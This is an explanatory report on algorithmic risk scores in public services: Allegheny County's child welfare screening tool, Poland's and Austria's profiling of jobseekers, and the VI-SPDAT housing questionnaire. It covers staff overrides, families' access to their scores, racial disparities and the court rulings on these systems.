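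De-Arteaga and colleagues were concerned that staff might override high scores more readily for wealthier families. They studied the period when the first version, which included benefits records, was in use. For referrals whose corrected score called for the "mandatory" label, they compared screen-in rates across neighbourhoods with different shares of households below the poverty line. The rates did not appear to vary with poverty, which is some reassurance that staff did not favour wealthier families in this way.

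It doesn't show whether staff corrected for poverty in the scores. Suppose benefits records had inflated 30 of every 100 high scores in poor neighbourhoods and 10 of every 100 in richer ones. If staff investigated 70% of high-scoring referrals regardless, the rate would be 70% in both places, and they would have corrected nothing. If they recognised the inflated scores and investigated only 40% of those families, the rates would be:

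- poor neighbourhoods: 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 40% = 61%
- richer neighbourhoods: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%

But if calls from poor neighbourhoods were also slightly more worrying, or staff were slightly more suspicious of families there, that could raise the first figure by six points and hide the correction. Equal rates could therefore mean either that screeners made no correction or that something else cancelled it out. Neighbourhood poverty is also a crude measure, because it doesn't show whether a particular family used Medicaid or received benefits.

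If workers investigate fewer poor families than they would by following the score, that doesn't prove they are correcting it for poverty. Teams in Larimer County investigated fewer even when they couldn't see the score.

Allegheny County could run a better test with records it already holds. It could recalculate past scores without the benefits and treatment records, then check whether staff overrode the original score more often in cases where the score fell most. It would also need to check whether the children whose cases staff chose not to investigate later came to more harm than other children with the same recalculated score. If they did not, that would be good evidence that screeners were correcting the scores and not just ignoring them.

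## Can families find out about a score and challenge it?

Allegheny County does not normally let parents see their AFST score, which leaves them almost no way to challenge it. A parent may know things that no screener does, such as that a record is wrong or that a relative on the referral moved out years ago. To contest a score, a family would need to be told that staff used a tool, see the score and the facts behind it, get wrong records corrected, and have the decision reviewed.

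The question affects a large share of families. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) cites an estimate that 37% of American children go through a child protection investigation before turning 18.

### What a family hears, and when

Nobody contacts the family when a screener runs the score. If the supervisor screens the referral out, the parents may never learn that anyone reported them, but the referral can still raise their score the next time someone calls. If the supervisor screens it in, an investigator visits and the parents learn about the allegation. The investigator can't tell them the score, because the county withholds it from investigators.

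The county did not tell families or their lawyers the scores, even in court, according to an April 2022 Associated Press (AP) story that the Pulitzer Center republished. Robin Frank, the Pittsburgh family lawyer, recalled that when a judge demanded a score, the county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case. Nico'Lee Biddle, a former contractor for the agency, used to ask officials why they had referred particular families, but she could see only the report and the decision, not the tool.

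It is unclear whether the 2022 rule still applies. The county's web page on the tool describes how staff use the score but doesn't mention access for families. The county still withheld scores from investigators in 2024, so it probably withheld them from parents as well.

The Hackneys, the couple with disabilities suing the county, heard about their high-risk label when they asked their caseworker how to get their daughter back, according to their lawyer's account in the ABA Journal. Their lawsuit may let them see the score itself, because each side in a federal case can demand relevant documents from the other.

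### The case for secrecy

In its 2017 response to an ethical review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded that consent and privacy were not concerns, because the tool used only data that screeners could already open and the county already had the right to use, and only the same staff would see the result. The reviewers, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, gave another reason in the department's *Ethical Analysis* (2017). A call to the hotline gives the county some grounds to look into a family without its consent, and the county would lack those grounds if it scored every child at birth.

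These are good reasons for running a score without asking permission. They don't explain why the county should not tell the family afterwards.

The risk of bias is a stronger reason to withhold scores from parents. The county told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that it kept scores from investigators "so as not to bias them", and parents who knew their score might tell the investigator. But this only supports withholding the score until the investigation ends. Court cases are harder, because parents with a low score, such as 4, would want the judge to see it, and the judge might then assume the worst about parents who didn't share theirs. A court could bar both sides from citing scores as evidence while still letting parents check the records used to produce them.

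Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, told the AP that giving parents their scores could discourage them from seeking services they need. Secrecy can have the same effect. Frank couldn't tell worried clients whether the county was watching them for using public assistance, and some of their fears may have been mistaken. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that under the first version of the tool, 45% of families had lower scores than similar families who did not receive public benefits. A parent who could see what went into the score would be less likely to give up food stamps unnecessarily.

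Bruce Noel, who oversees the screeners, was torn about sharing scores because the tool is complex. The county also has to protect callers, because Pennsylvania law keeps the identity of people who report abuse confidential. A score from 1 to 20 reveals nothing about the caller, but a full list of inputs might if it included an allegation that only a teacher could have made. The county could remove such details, as agencies already do when they release abuse reports to the people named in them.

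In 2022, Douglas County, Colorado, said it would give scores to families who asked. Larimer County, also in Colorado, planned to share them if it kept its tool after the trial, and one of its managers, Thad Paul, told the AP that it was "unethical not to share the score with families". Neither county uses scores to set a default decision, as Allegheny does, so Allegheny has more reason to tell families.

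### What the law offers

European data protection law covers all four steps, at least in principle:

| | Allegheny County | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None when staff run a score | Organisations must generally tell people how they use their data |
| Access | None for families or their lawyers, as of 2022 | People can ask for a copy of their data |
| Correction | Staff can flag a score, and old reports expire | People can have inaccurate data corrected |
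| Review | Courts review removals but not screening decisions | People can contest some decisions made solely by automated means |

European countries can restrict these rights where disclosure would put someone else at risk, which could include a child. But a government needs a reason for the restriction. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system that flagged people for possible benefit fraud. The court ruled that the system violated the right to private life, partly because the public could not check how it worked and the government had no duty to tell people it had flagged them.

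American state laws give a scored family much less. A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires state agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, but parents never interact with a hotline score. A 2025 Kentucky law is broader. It requires state bodies to disclose when a high-risk AI system helps inform a decision about a citizen. It is doubtful whether the Kentucky law covers a points-based form such as the state's own intake tool.

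Errors are hard to correct in Allegheny because the score draws on so many records. Staff can report a score that looks wrong, but parents have no equivalent option. In the survey six months after the launch, nearly three quarters of screeners said they occasionally came across a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. The audit of the AFST found that there is no way to amend past data, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds the ACLU and its partner in the audit.

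Pennsylvania requires agencies to delete unfounded reports after a year and 120 days, and founded ones generally after five years and 120 days. Once a report is deleted from the case management system, the AFST can no longer use it. This helps families with old reports, but not families whose recent records contain errors.

State law also lets people appeal to have an inaccurate finding of abuse amended or removed from ChildLine, the state's child abuse registry. However, the score affects only GPS referrals, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) notes that a GPS investigation cannot put anyone on the registry. This spares parents a serious penalty, but it leaves them nothing to appeal. Parents may have more success correcting medical records, since federal privacy law lets patients ask a clinic to amend an error, but they would first have to guess that the record had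 counted against them.

Families get a court review late, if at all. When the AP asked about the score's influence, Dalton said that cases that go to court have a judge and lawyers on both sides. But the judge decides whether a child should leave home, not whether the county should have investigated, and most investigations never reach a judge. Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher at the University of Chicago, told the AP that the first decision matters most, because a child's chance of removal rises once the family has contact with the hotline or an investigator.

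Disabled parents can also file a discrimination complaint, because federal law bars child welfare agencies that take federal money from discriminating against them. A rule that the US Department of Health and Human Services issued in May 2024 requires these agencies to base assessments of parenting ability on evidence and to test what a parent can actually do. Whether a hotline score counts as such an assessment is open to argument. Parents can file a complaint without seeing the score, as Frank did on Andrew Hackney's behalf, but they will struggle to show that a disability raised it.

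### Does a worker's discretion make notice unnecessary?

County policy describes the score as "only an additional piece of information" that should never override a worker's judgement. Telling families about the score might seem pointless if it had no more influence than that.

But scores change decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of the highest-risk referrals jumped once staff could see scores. Under the first version of the tool, staff screened in 61% of referrals with the "mandatory" label, 47% of other high-scoring ones, 42% of medium ones and 31% of low ones. On their own, these differences are weak evidence of the scores' effect, since staff would have investigated high-risk families more often even without a score.

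Staff discretion also protects families least when a score is too high, which is when they most need protection, because staff seldom caught these errors. Parents have a strong reason to look for the errors that screeners miss.

Faced with a similar argument about human discretion, the European Union's highest court ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. How much the outcome depends on the score seems a better test than whether a person signs off on it. Austria's courts have had to work out how the ruling's reasoning applies to jobseekers' scores.

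The county has a good reason not to warn families in advance. A violent parent could pressure a child to stay silent, and screening often can't wait for a dispute over records to be settled. Notice would therefore usually come too late to stop an investigation, but it would still help with the next one. About 60% of children in Larimer County had another referral during the trial, so an uncorrected error in a record has a good chance of being counted again.

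Telling screened-out families is harder to justify. At 2017 volumes and the first version's overall screen-in rate, Allegheny would send about 6,900 notices a year to people who might otherwise never know that anyone had reported them. Some would blame a neighbour or the child. A sensible compromise would be to give investigated families the score and the main records behind it when the case closes, and to give other families the same information if they ask. The investigator would still not see the score during the investigation.

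### Whom the developers asked

Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, held workshops in the United States with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency employees and service providers. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithmic decisions largely because they already distrusted the child welfare system. The researchers recommend more transparency and better communication, which would probably help. But if the distrust comes from how caseworkers treat families, explaining the score will not remove it. Two of the researchers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, helped build the AFST, and the workshops took place in 2018, when the county had been using it for about two years.

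*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) describes seven later workshops in which 35 people who had been affected by the system or worked in it discussed whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. Participants worried that the tools would entrench existing problems, and some proposed alternatives that needed little or no technology. A right to see and correct a score would not satisfy someone who thinks the county should not score families.

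In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined 22 documents about three public systems, eight of them about the AFST. They found no document that recorded scored families as participants, though the process evaluation lists agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge among the stakeholders. They also found no sign that the county had considered the objection, raised in the 2018 workshops, that the tool treats poverty as a failing in parents.

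The Allegheny County Department of Human Services held three open meetings and invited more than 30 groups, including the ACLU. Parents may have attended, even though there is no record of it. But the department's account doesn't include what anyone said at the meetings, so nobody can check whether a parent's objection changed anything.

Oakland, California, gives residents a stronger role in decisions about surveillance technology. Its city council must consider a privacy commission's recommendation before approving a new system. But Pandey and Saxena report that the commission consists of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and that a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to hand over documents the commission had requested.

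Agreeing on what makes a score fair would also be difficult. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, 12 parents and social workers looked at pairs of cases and showed little agreement about which families the model should treat alike. An appeal panel would need a clearer standard than whether a score seems fair.

### The Hello Baby opt-out

Allegheny County lets families refuse a score in another programme, Hello Baby, which launched fully in September 2020. It offers parents of newborns voluntary help, from a texting service to a social worker who can help with nappies, housing or treatment. A predictive risk model selects families for the most intensive help by estimating the chance that a court will remove the baby before the age of three.

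According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), parents receive a postcard in hospital and another at home, and have two weeks to opt out before the county runs the model. They can also opt out online or by phone. The county does not keep the result. It gives outreach organisations only a list of families to contact, and pledges never to use the model in child welfare investigations. Outside reviewers pressed for enough technical detail for others to scrutinise the model, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) promised to publish its methodology, ethics and evaluation reports.

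The different treatment follows from Dare and Gambrill's argument, since nobody has reported these parents. Mistakes also do less harm. The county expected to offer the most intensive help to about 650 families a year, and only about 20% of those the model ranks highest would go on to have a child removed, so the other 520 or so would get an offer they could decline. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider shift from predicting maltreatment towards preventive systems like this, because errors in the earlier tools were so harmful.

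Even so, the opt-out is weaker than real consent. The county scores any family that does not reply, including parents who never read the postcard. The county says the card gives general information about the programme, so parents who do read it may not realise that a computer model is about to assess them. Families also do not learn their result.

Accepting help can also carry a risk, because the professionals who provide it must report suspected maltreatment. The county promises never to report a family just for declining help. But it expected about 40% of the families eligible for the most intensive help to already have an open child welfare case, and those parents may not feel free to turn down an offer from the department that is investigating them.

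## How did job counsellors in Poland and Austria use computed profiles?

From May 2014 to June 2019, labour offices in Poland placed everyone who registered as unemployed in one of three computed profiles, which limited the help a person could get. Unlike parents offered Hello Baby, unemployed people could refuse a profile only by giving up their registration, which many needed for health insurance. Counsellors could change a profile but almost never did. Austria planned a similar system and gave its counsellors the same power, but litigation over how much that power mattered went on for years and outlasted the project.

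### From 24 answers to one of three profiles

Before 2014, Polish counsellors could choose almost any help their office offered for each person. The government considered this inefficient and arbitrary, and presented profiling as an objective replacement. According to Poland's constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny (2018), a set of 24 questions measured a person's distance from the labour market and readiness to work. The software filled in the first eight answers from the registration record, including age, sex, education and time out of work. The counsellor asked about the rest and ticked the answers on a fixed list that the unemployed person did not see.

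The software scored each answer from 0 to 8 points. Low education, long unemployment, not looking for work and registering to claim social assistance earned the most points. People with few points went into profile I and people with many into profile III. The shares below come from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin.

| Profile | Meant for | Help available | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work by themselves | Job placement, with training or grants in justified cases | 2% |
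| II | People who needed some support | Almost everything the office offered | 65% |
| III | People far from the labour market, or thought not to want work | Special programmes, supported jobs and work in social cooperatives | 33% |

In practice, people in profile III often got no help. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports that offices hardly ever ran the programmes reserved for this profile. In one office, counsellors met people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year.

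### What the 0.58% counts

Counsellors changed the computed profile in 0.58% of all profilings. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska take this figure from a letter that the labour ministry sent to the directors of labour offices in 2015. It counts only changes made after the software had produced a result. The same letter reported that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once.

The two figures are compatible if most of the counsellors who had ever changed a profile had done so only a few times. Poland had an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014. If each counsellor had profiled that many people once, changes to 0.58% of profiles would mean an average of 1.4 changes per counsellor, or fewer than three per counsellor who had ever made one.

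The rate of profile changes also varied widely between offices, which the national figure does not show. The Trybunał Konstytucyjny cites data that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected from 35 offices in 2015. Staff in some offices changed profiles fairly often and on their own initiative, while staff in others almost never did, or did so only if the unemployed person asked in writing. Rates differed even between offices with similar numbers of unemployed people, which suggests that they depended on local practice as well as on the quality of the computed profiles.

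### Why counsellors left the profile alone

Counsellors had to type a justification into the system if they changed a computed profile, but not if they accepted it. The software displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded all changes, and the ministry could inspect them.

Counsellors also had very little time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions that the software had not already answered. Spending two minutes writing a justification would have lengthened the average interview by more than a third. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

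The ministry's handbook described this power narrowly, as a way for counsellors to change a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. That description suits a counsellor who suspects someone of lying, but it is less encouraging to one who believes the person and thinks the questionnaire has missed something important.

Some counsellors also had reasons to welcome a low profile. The ministry rewarded offices for getting people into work, and staff could receive the money as bonuses, so they had an incentive to concentrate on people who would find jobs easily. One manager called this "picking raisins". A counsellor in another interview described profile III as "a big plus" because "I don't have to take care of them". Many staff believed that people in this profile had registered only for the insurance. They were partly right about motives. Flaszyńska (2020),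 in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports that 41% of people who registered in the first half of 2019 gave health insurance as their main reason, though they may still have wanted a job.

### Choosing the answers

Counsellors could also influence the profile before the software computed it, much as child protection workers can by altering answers on a risk form. They decided whether to ask a question, how to explain it, and which listed answer best matched what the person had said.

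One question was about what made it hard for the person to take up work, and none of its 22 possible answers covered homelessness or a criminal record. A counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if employers turned a homeless man away because he had no address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if the problem was his hygiene. Other counsellors asked further questions until they found a listed problem, such as poor health. Some made sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score was.

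Another question was what people would do to improve their chances of finding work. Someone might agree to commute for three hours a day, but only for a good salary. The listed answers didn't include that condition, so the counsellor had to decide whether this counted as readiness. The unemployed person couldn't see which answer the counsellor had ticked, so they couldn't correct it.

Counsellors made most of these choices because they had to pick from a fixed list even when an answer did not fit the options well, not because they were trying to manipulate the score. The override rate does not include these choices, even when they determined the profile.

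Unemployed people also influenced the answers. The ministry had told counsellors to hide the questionnaire because it feared that people would lie to get help they were not entitled to. Flaszyńska reports that after the questions began to circulate online, some people instead gave answers that would put them in profile III, so that the office would lose interest in them.

### Does a low override rate mean agreement?

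An override appears in the records only if the counsellor disagrees with the computed profile, has not already settled the matter through the answers, and thinks a change is worth the trouble:

recorded rate = would-be disagreement × share not settled through the answers × share worth the trouble

The recorded rate of official changes isn't enough to tell how often counsellors disagreed with profiles. Suppose they would have disagreed with 10% of the profiles produced by a neutral reading of people's answers. If they settled 60% of those cases through the way they filled in the questionnaire, and thought 15% of the rest worth an official change, the recorded rate would be 10% × 40% × 15% = 0.6%. The rate would be the same if counsellors disagreed with only 0.6% of profiles and reported every disagreement.

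Other evidence points to much more disagreement than the 0.58% figure suggests. In a ministry survey of 327 labour offices in spring 2016, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct support better, and another 21.4% found it hard to say. About 88% thought the law attached the wrong kinds of help to the profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) also found in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. They attribute this reluctance to national policy, office conditions and the use of less visible workarounds.

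The survey doesn't prove that the profiles were wrong, however. An office could accept that a man was far from the labour market and still object that profile III offered him nothing. Counsellors could also reasonably ignore many small mistakes, because profile II gave access to almost everything and moving someone between profiles I and II often made little practical difference.

The mistakes that mattered were those that put people in profile III. Even if every recorded change had moved someone out of that profile, counsellors would have moved fewer than 2% of the people the software placed there (0.58 ÷ 33). By comparison, Allegheny's staff, who could alter few of the facts behind a score, overrode more than a third of "mandatory" labels.

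A labour office could directly measure how often counsellors agree with the software by asking them to choose profiles for a sample of people before seeing its results. The answers a counsellor ticked would still affect the computed profile, so a second counsellor would need to fill in the questionnaire independently, using a recording of the interview. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) uses the Polish case to develop a broader framework that traces how staff oversee an algorithm to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. On that view, an override rate reflects an office's rules and workload as much as its counsellors' opinions.

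### The Tribunal and the end of profiling

Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights challenged profiling before the Constitutional Tribunal in December 2016. The Commissioner objected that people had no proper way to appeal against a profile, and that a ministerial regulation, not a statute, determined what personal data the offices used.

The labour minister replied that people could ask for a new profile at any time, and argued that an appeal would require officials to assess a conversation that nobody had recorded. This was a real practical difficulty, but it also undermined the claim that profiling was objective, because it implied that a profile depended heavily on how the counsellor had conducted the interview. Parliament and the Prosecutor General instead described profiling as a technical step that did not finally decide anyone's rights.

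On 6 June 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled unanimously that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile. But it struck down the provision that let the minister decide how to set profiles, because rules on collecting personal data belonged in a statute. The provision would lapse 12 months after the ruling's official publication.

The ruling therefore did not depend on how rarely counsellors overrode the software. Parliament could have kept profiling by writing the rules into law, but it abolished the system. From mid-June 2019, offices could again offer anyone any kind of help. Flaszyńska attributes the abolition mainly to the ruling and to the poor results of the ministry's evaluation in labour offices. State auditors had also found that unemployed people in most of the offices they inspected struggled to understand some of the profiling questions.

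Another grievance had been that the scoring was secret. Panoptykon (2016) had called for more transparency, and in April 2016 an administrative court ruled that the profiling rules were public information. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace differences between the law and the algorithm to decisions made behind the scenes during its development.

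The questionnaire itself remained as an optional aid. Flaszyńska reports that the ministry simplified it and let counsellors type in answers that didn't fit the list, but kept the method of calculating the two scales. The result no longer determines a profile, so a counsellor who disagrees with it doesn't have to override anything.

### Austria's two forecasts

Austria's Public Employment Service, the AMS, began developing its own model in 2016. The Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) sorted jobseekers into three groups, but it used statistical forecasts instead of points. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, give the definitions:

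- **High chances:** a more than 66% chance of at least three months' work in the next seven months.
- **Low chances:** a less than 25% chance of at least six months' work in the next two years.
- **Middle chances:** everyone else.

The AMS planned to shift resources from people with low chances of finding work to people with middling chances. As in Poland, the people whom the model classified as hardest to place stood to lose.

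In 2018 the AMS published a formula for one version of the short-term forecast. Like the first AFST, it used logistic regression. Being a woman had a weight of −0.14, and care duties added another −0.15, but only for women.

If a man's record gives him a total of 0.90, the software converts it into a forecast probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.90), or 71%, which puts him in the high group. A woman with care duties and an otherwise identical record has a total of 0.90 − 0.14 − 0.15 = 0.61, which gives 65%. This is just below the 66% threshold, so she is in the middle group if her two-year forecast is at least 25%.

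This might benefit her, since the AMS wanted to concentrate support on the middle group. But if the same deductions applied to the two-year forecast, a man with a 28% chance would be in the middle group, while a woman with care duties and the same record would have a 23% chance. That would put her in the low group, where she could lose access to the support he received.

The weights reflected how past jobseekers had fared, so they could include the effects of discrimination by employers. A counsellor could correct for one woman's circumstances, such as having a mother who looked after her children. Deciding what to do about the weight for being a woman would be much harder, because it applied to every woman the counsellor saw. Ignoring it might make the forecast less accurate, but accepting it might mean that women lost help because employers had treated other women unfairly.

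### What the Austrian judges wanted to know

Austrian counsellors were allowed to correct the computed value. On paper, AMS guidelines gave them further discretion by telling them to discuss a jobseeker's wishes, career and reasons for being unemployed, according to Austria's supreme administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). OeAW's *AMS algorithm* summarises a 2020 study that nevertheless predicted far-reaching consequences for staff and jobseekers.

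Use of the system was to become compulsory on 1 January 2021, but the data protection authority stopped it first. The dispute lasted five years:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2020 | The data protection authority prohibits AMAS without a specific legal basis |
| December 2020 | The Federal Administrative Court lifts the ban |
| 21 December 2023 | The supreme administrative court overturns that judgment and orders a new review |
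| 1 September 2025 | The Federal Administrative Court finds no breach of data protection law |

The EU court ruled on credit scores two weeks before the 2023 judgment, so the Austrian courts had to consider how much the computed value influenced counsellors, as well as whether a human made the final decision.

In 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court concluded that counsellors did more than rubber-stamp the result. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court found they kept full authority to decide. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court relied on counsellors' training, their explicit permission to correct the value, and the personal interview that always came before the assessment.

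These requirements are sensible, but Poland's experience shows that they may guarantee little. Polish counsellors also interviewed everyone and had explicit permission to change the result. Austrian counsellors with more time and better training might have used that permission more often. To answer this, we would need a record of how often counsellors changed a jobseeker's group, how long they took, and whether their managers discouraged changes. Austria has no such record from normal working conditions because AMAS never reached compulsory nationwide use.

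The AMS gained little from winning in court. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had already been required to delete all data connected with AMAS, and that the project has ended for good.

### Would counsellors have predicted better?

*Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compared three forecasts of whether the same newly unemployed people in Germany would find work within six months. The jobseekers estimated their own chances, their caseworkers said whether they expected them to succeed, and a machine-learning model predicted the outcome from administrative records.

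The jobseekers' and caseworkers' forecasts sometimes contained information the model had missed. Another version of the paper adds that this was true of caseworkers "to a lesser extent". The comparison slightly disadvantages the caseworkers, because they gave a yes or no while the jobseekers gave a probability. A caseworker who thinks one jobseeker has a 55% chance and another has a 95% chance would answer yes for both, so the answers leave out some of what the caseworker knows.

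A forecast can add information even when it is often wrong. Suppose a model gives each of 100 people a 50% chance of finding work, and 50 do. A caseworker expects 60 to succeed, and 36 of them do. She expects the other 40 to fail, but 14 succeed. She is wrong about 38 people, but she has separated a group with a 60% success rate from one with a 35% rate, which the model could not do. An office would gain by combining her forecasts with the model's, though it might lose if she replaced the model's forecasts with her own in cases where the model could distinguish between people.

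The German results also suggest asking jobseekers about their chances of finding work. Poland's questionnaire asked people how likely they were to find a job on their own, but the answer affected what help they could get, which gave them a reason not to be candid.

Even a perfect forecast of who will find work does not show whose chances a training course would improve, and those people may have high, middling or low predicted chances. *Algorithmic Profiling*, a later evaluation of the Austrian model, found no systematic evidence that programmes worked less well for people with low predicted chances than for those with middling ones. The AMS's plan to move resources from the low group to the middle group would therefore not have brought the expected gains in efficiency. A counsellor who moved a jobseeker from the low group to the middle group might have improved that person's access to help,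 but correcting individual forecasts would not have fixed the rule that gave the low group less.

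## How much discretion is left when a score ranks people for housing?

Workers in American homelessness services can rarely move a person up or down a housing waiting list, but they still influence who gets housed. They choose how to ask the questions used to calculate a score, sometimes choose which assessment to use, and decide how hard to look for someone when a place opens. The ranking is supposed to put people in the worst situations first, which is the opposite of Austria's plan for jobseekers.

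### Coordinated entry

Local services use a system called coordinated entry to assess homeless people, rank them and refer them to housing. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) made it a condition of its main homelessness grants in 2012. These grants go to about 400 local networks of agencies called continuums of care.

Coordinated entry exists partly to limit caseworkers' discretion. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) describes its aim as replacing ad hoc, first-come-first-served help with clear entry points and a shared database of clients and services. Moses and Oliva (2022), in *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward*, describe another older arrangement, in which caseworkers alone chose who received housing. A person's chance of housing could then depend largely on which caseworker they happened to get, and nothing checked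 that caseworker's biases.

The most sought-after places are in permanent supportive housing, which has no time limit and comes with support services. It is for homeless people with disabilities and families with a disabled member, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HUD's FY2026 Continuum of Care Program Competition* (2026). Others may get rapid rehousing, which pays rent for a short time, or transitional housing, which lasts up to 24 months. Many get neither, and in the county that Kuo, Jones and colleagues studied in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), the homes that fall vacant can serve fewer than half of homeless people.

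### The VI-SPDAT

For most of the past decade, the best-known ranking tool was a questionnaire, the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). The consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions released it in 2013, and by 2015 communities in at least 39 states had adopted it.

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) describes the version used in Los Angeles, which has 34 mostly yes-or-no questions about housing history, personal risks, daily life and health, and produces a score from 0 to 17. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), a score of 8 or more put a person in line for permanent supportive housing, with higher scores first.

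*Discretionary Trees* (2023) reproduces the scoring as closely as its data allow. Its version gives one point to anyone who has used at least one of six kinds of service, so a man who has used HIV, mental health and substance abuse services gets the same point as a man who has used only one of them.

The evidence that the scores are predictive is mixed. Moses and Oliva cite one study in which the youth version predicted who would become homeless again, and another in which the adult version did not. Allegheny County's 2018 analysis found that the questionnaire did not effectively identify the people at greatest risk. Returning to homelessness is an imperfect test of the scores because high scorers are more likely to get the housing that prevents it.

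The score also depends on who asks the questions. NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools* (2025) summarises a study of assessments in Utah between 2014 and 2022. The VI-SPDAT's questions did not fit together well as a measure of one thing, and repeat scores agreed more closely when the same worker did both assessments. Familiarity may make clients more open, as the Utah researchers suggest, but a worker might also remember the earlier answers.

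At least three studies have found racial disparities in the scores. In Allegheny County, Black clients averaged 7.5 and white clients 8.4. This gap could reflect a real difference in risk, but a later model built from county records rated the two groups about equally (6.5 and 6.3 out of 10), so the questionnaire probably understated Black clients' risk relative to white clients'. But the model is not a neutral standard, because one of the outcomes it predicts is jail, which depends on policing as well as on a person's vulnerability.

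### What people will tell a stranger

One explanation for Black clients' lower scores is that they disclose less. Homeless Hub (2021) points to distrust of health services and discriminatory policing, which would make people reluctant to report illness or illegal behaviour. The questions are intrusive enough for this reluctance to matter. In the county that Kuo and colleagues studied, one question on the older questionnaire asks whether people exchange sex for money, run drugs, or have unprotected sex with strangers.

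Suppose a woman in Los Angeles has 7 points when the worker reaches a question like that, and a truthful yes would raise her score to 8 and put her in the queue for permanent supportive housing. She may say yes if she trusts the worker, but say no if she fears that the answer will reach the police. The worker can make a truthful answer more likely by choosing a private room, explaining why the question matters, or waiting for a second meeting.

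Interviews by Karusala and colleagues (2019) support this account. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the policymakers and caseworkers interviewed had mixed feelings about how objective the VI-SPDAT was. Scores depended on clients' trust and wish for privacy, and on workers' skill at prompting clients and judging how mood or mental state affected clients' answers.

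Clients may not know how an honest answer affects their score. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Black and Latino People* (2023) quotes an instruction to workers: "DO NOT VOLUNTEER THE SCORE OR THE SCORING PROCESS". Withholding this information may deter people from exaggerating, but it also leaves a frightened client with no reason to admit something embarrassing. People who guess how the scoring works have an advantage. A formerly homeless person told Kuo and colleagues, "I'm a really good test taker. That's how I got in".

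### The end of the VI-SPDAT

In December 2020 OrgCode announced that it would phase out the VI-SPDAT. It agreed with critics that the questionnaire had not been designed with racial or gender equity in mind, but said its lawyers or advisers had warned that adding race or gender as a factor would break fair housing law. It also blamed much of the trouble on communities, because the VI-SPDAT was a quick way to sort people before a fuller assessment and many communities had let the total score decide who got housing.

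The makers had therefore left room for judgement, which local agencies then removed. OrgCode is partly responsible, because it gave the form away without insisting on training, which it now thinks may have been a mistake. OrgCode's *TAY VI-SPDAT*, the version for young people, states that "no special training is required".

No single tool has replaced the VI-SPDAT. Support for its last version ended in 2022, but communities could keep using the form, and Cheng and colleagues still called it the most common tool in 2024. USC's *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023) describes work on a replacement in Los Angeles. The city now uses a revised version and treats the score as a test of eligibility instead of a strict order, which gives staff more discretion because they no longer have to take eligible people in order of their scores. Allegheny County switched to a predictive model.

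Managers have also worked around the tool. For *Making BIPOC Lives Matter*, Grainger and Gaede (2023) interviewed 35 people from 28 homelessness systems and found that managers resisted practices they thought kept Black, Indigenous and other clients of colour from getting housed.

### What federal rules require now

HUD requires communities to use a standard process that puts the most vulnerable people first, but its 2012 rule let communities choose the tool. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 have mainly been about what kind of housing people in the queue receive.

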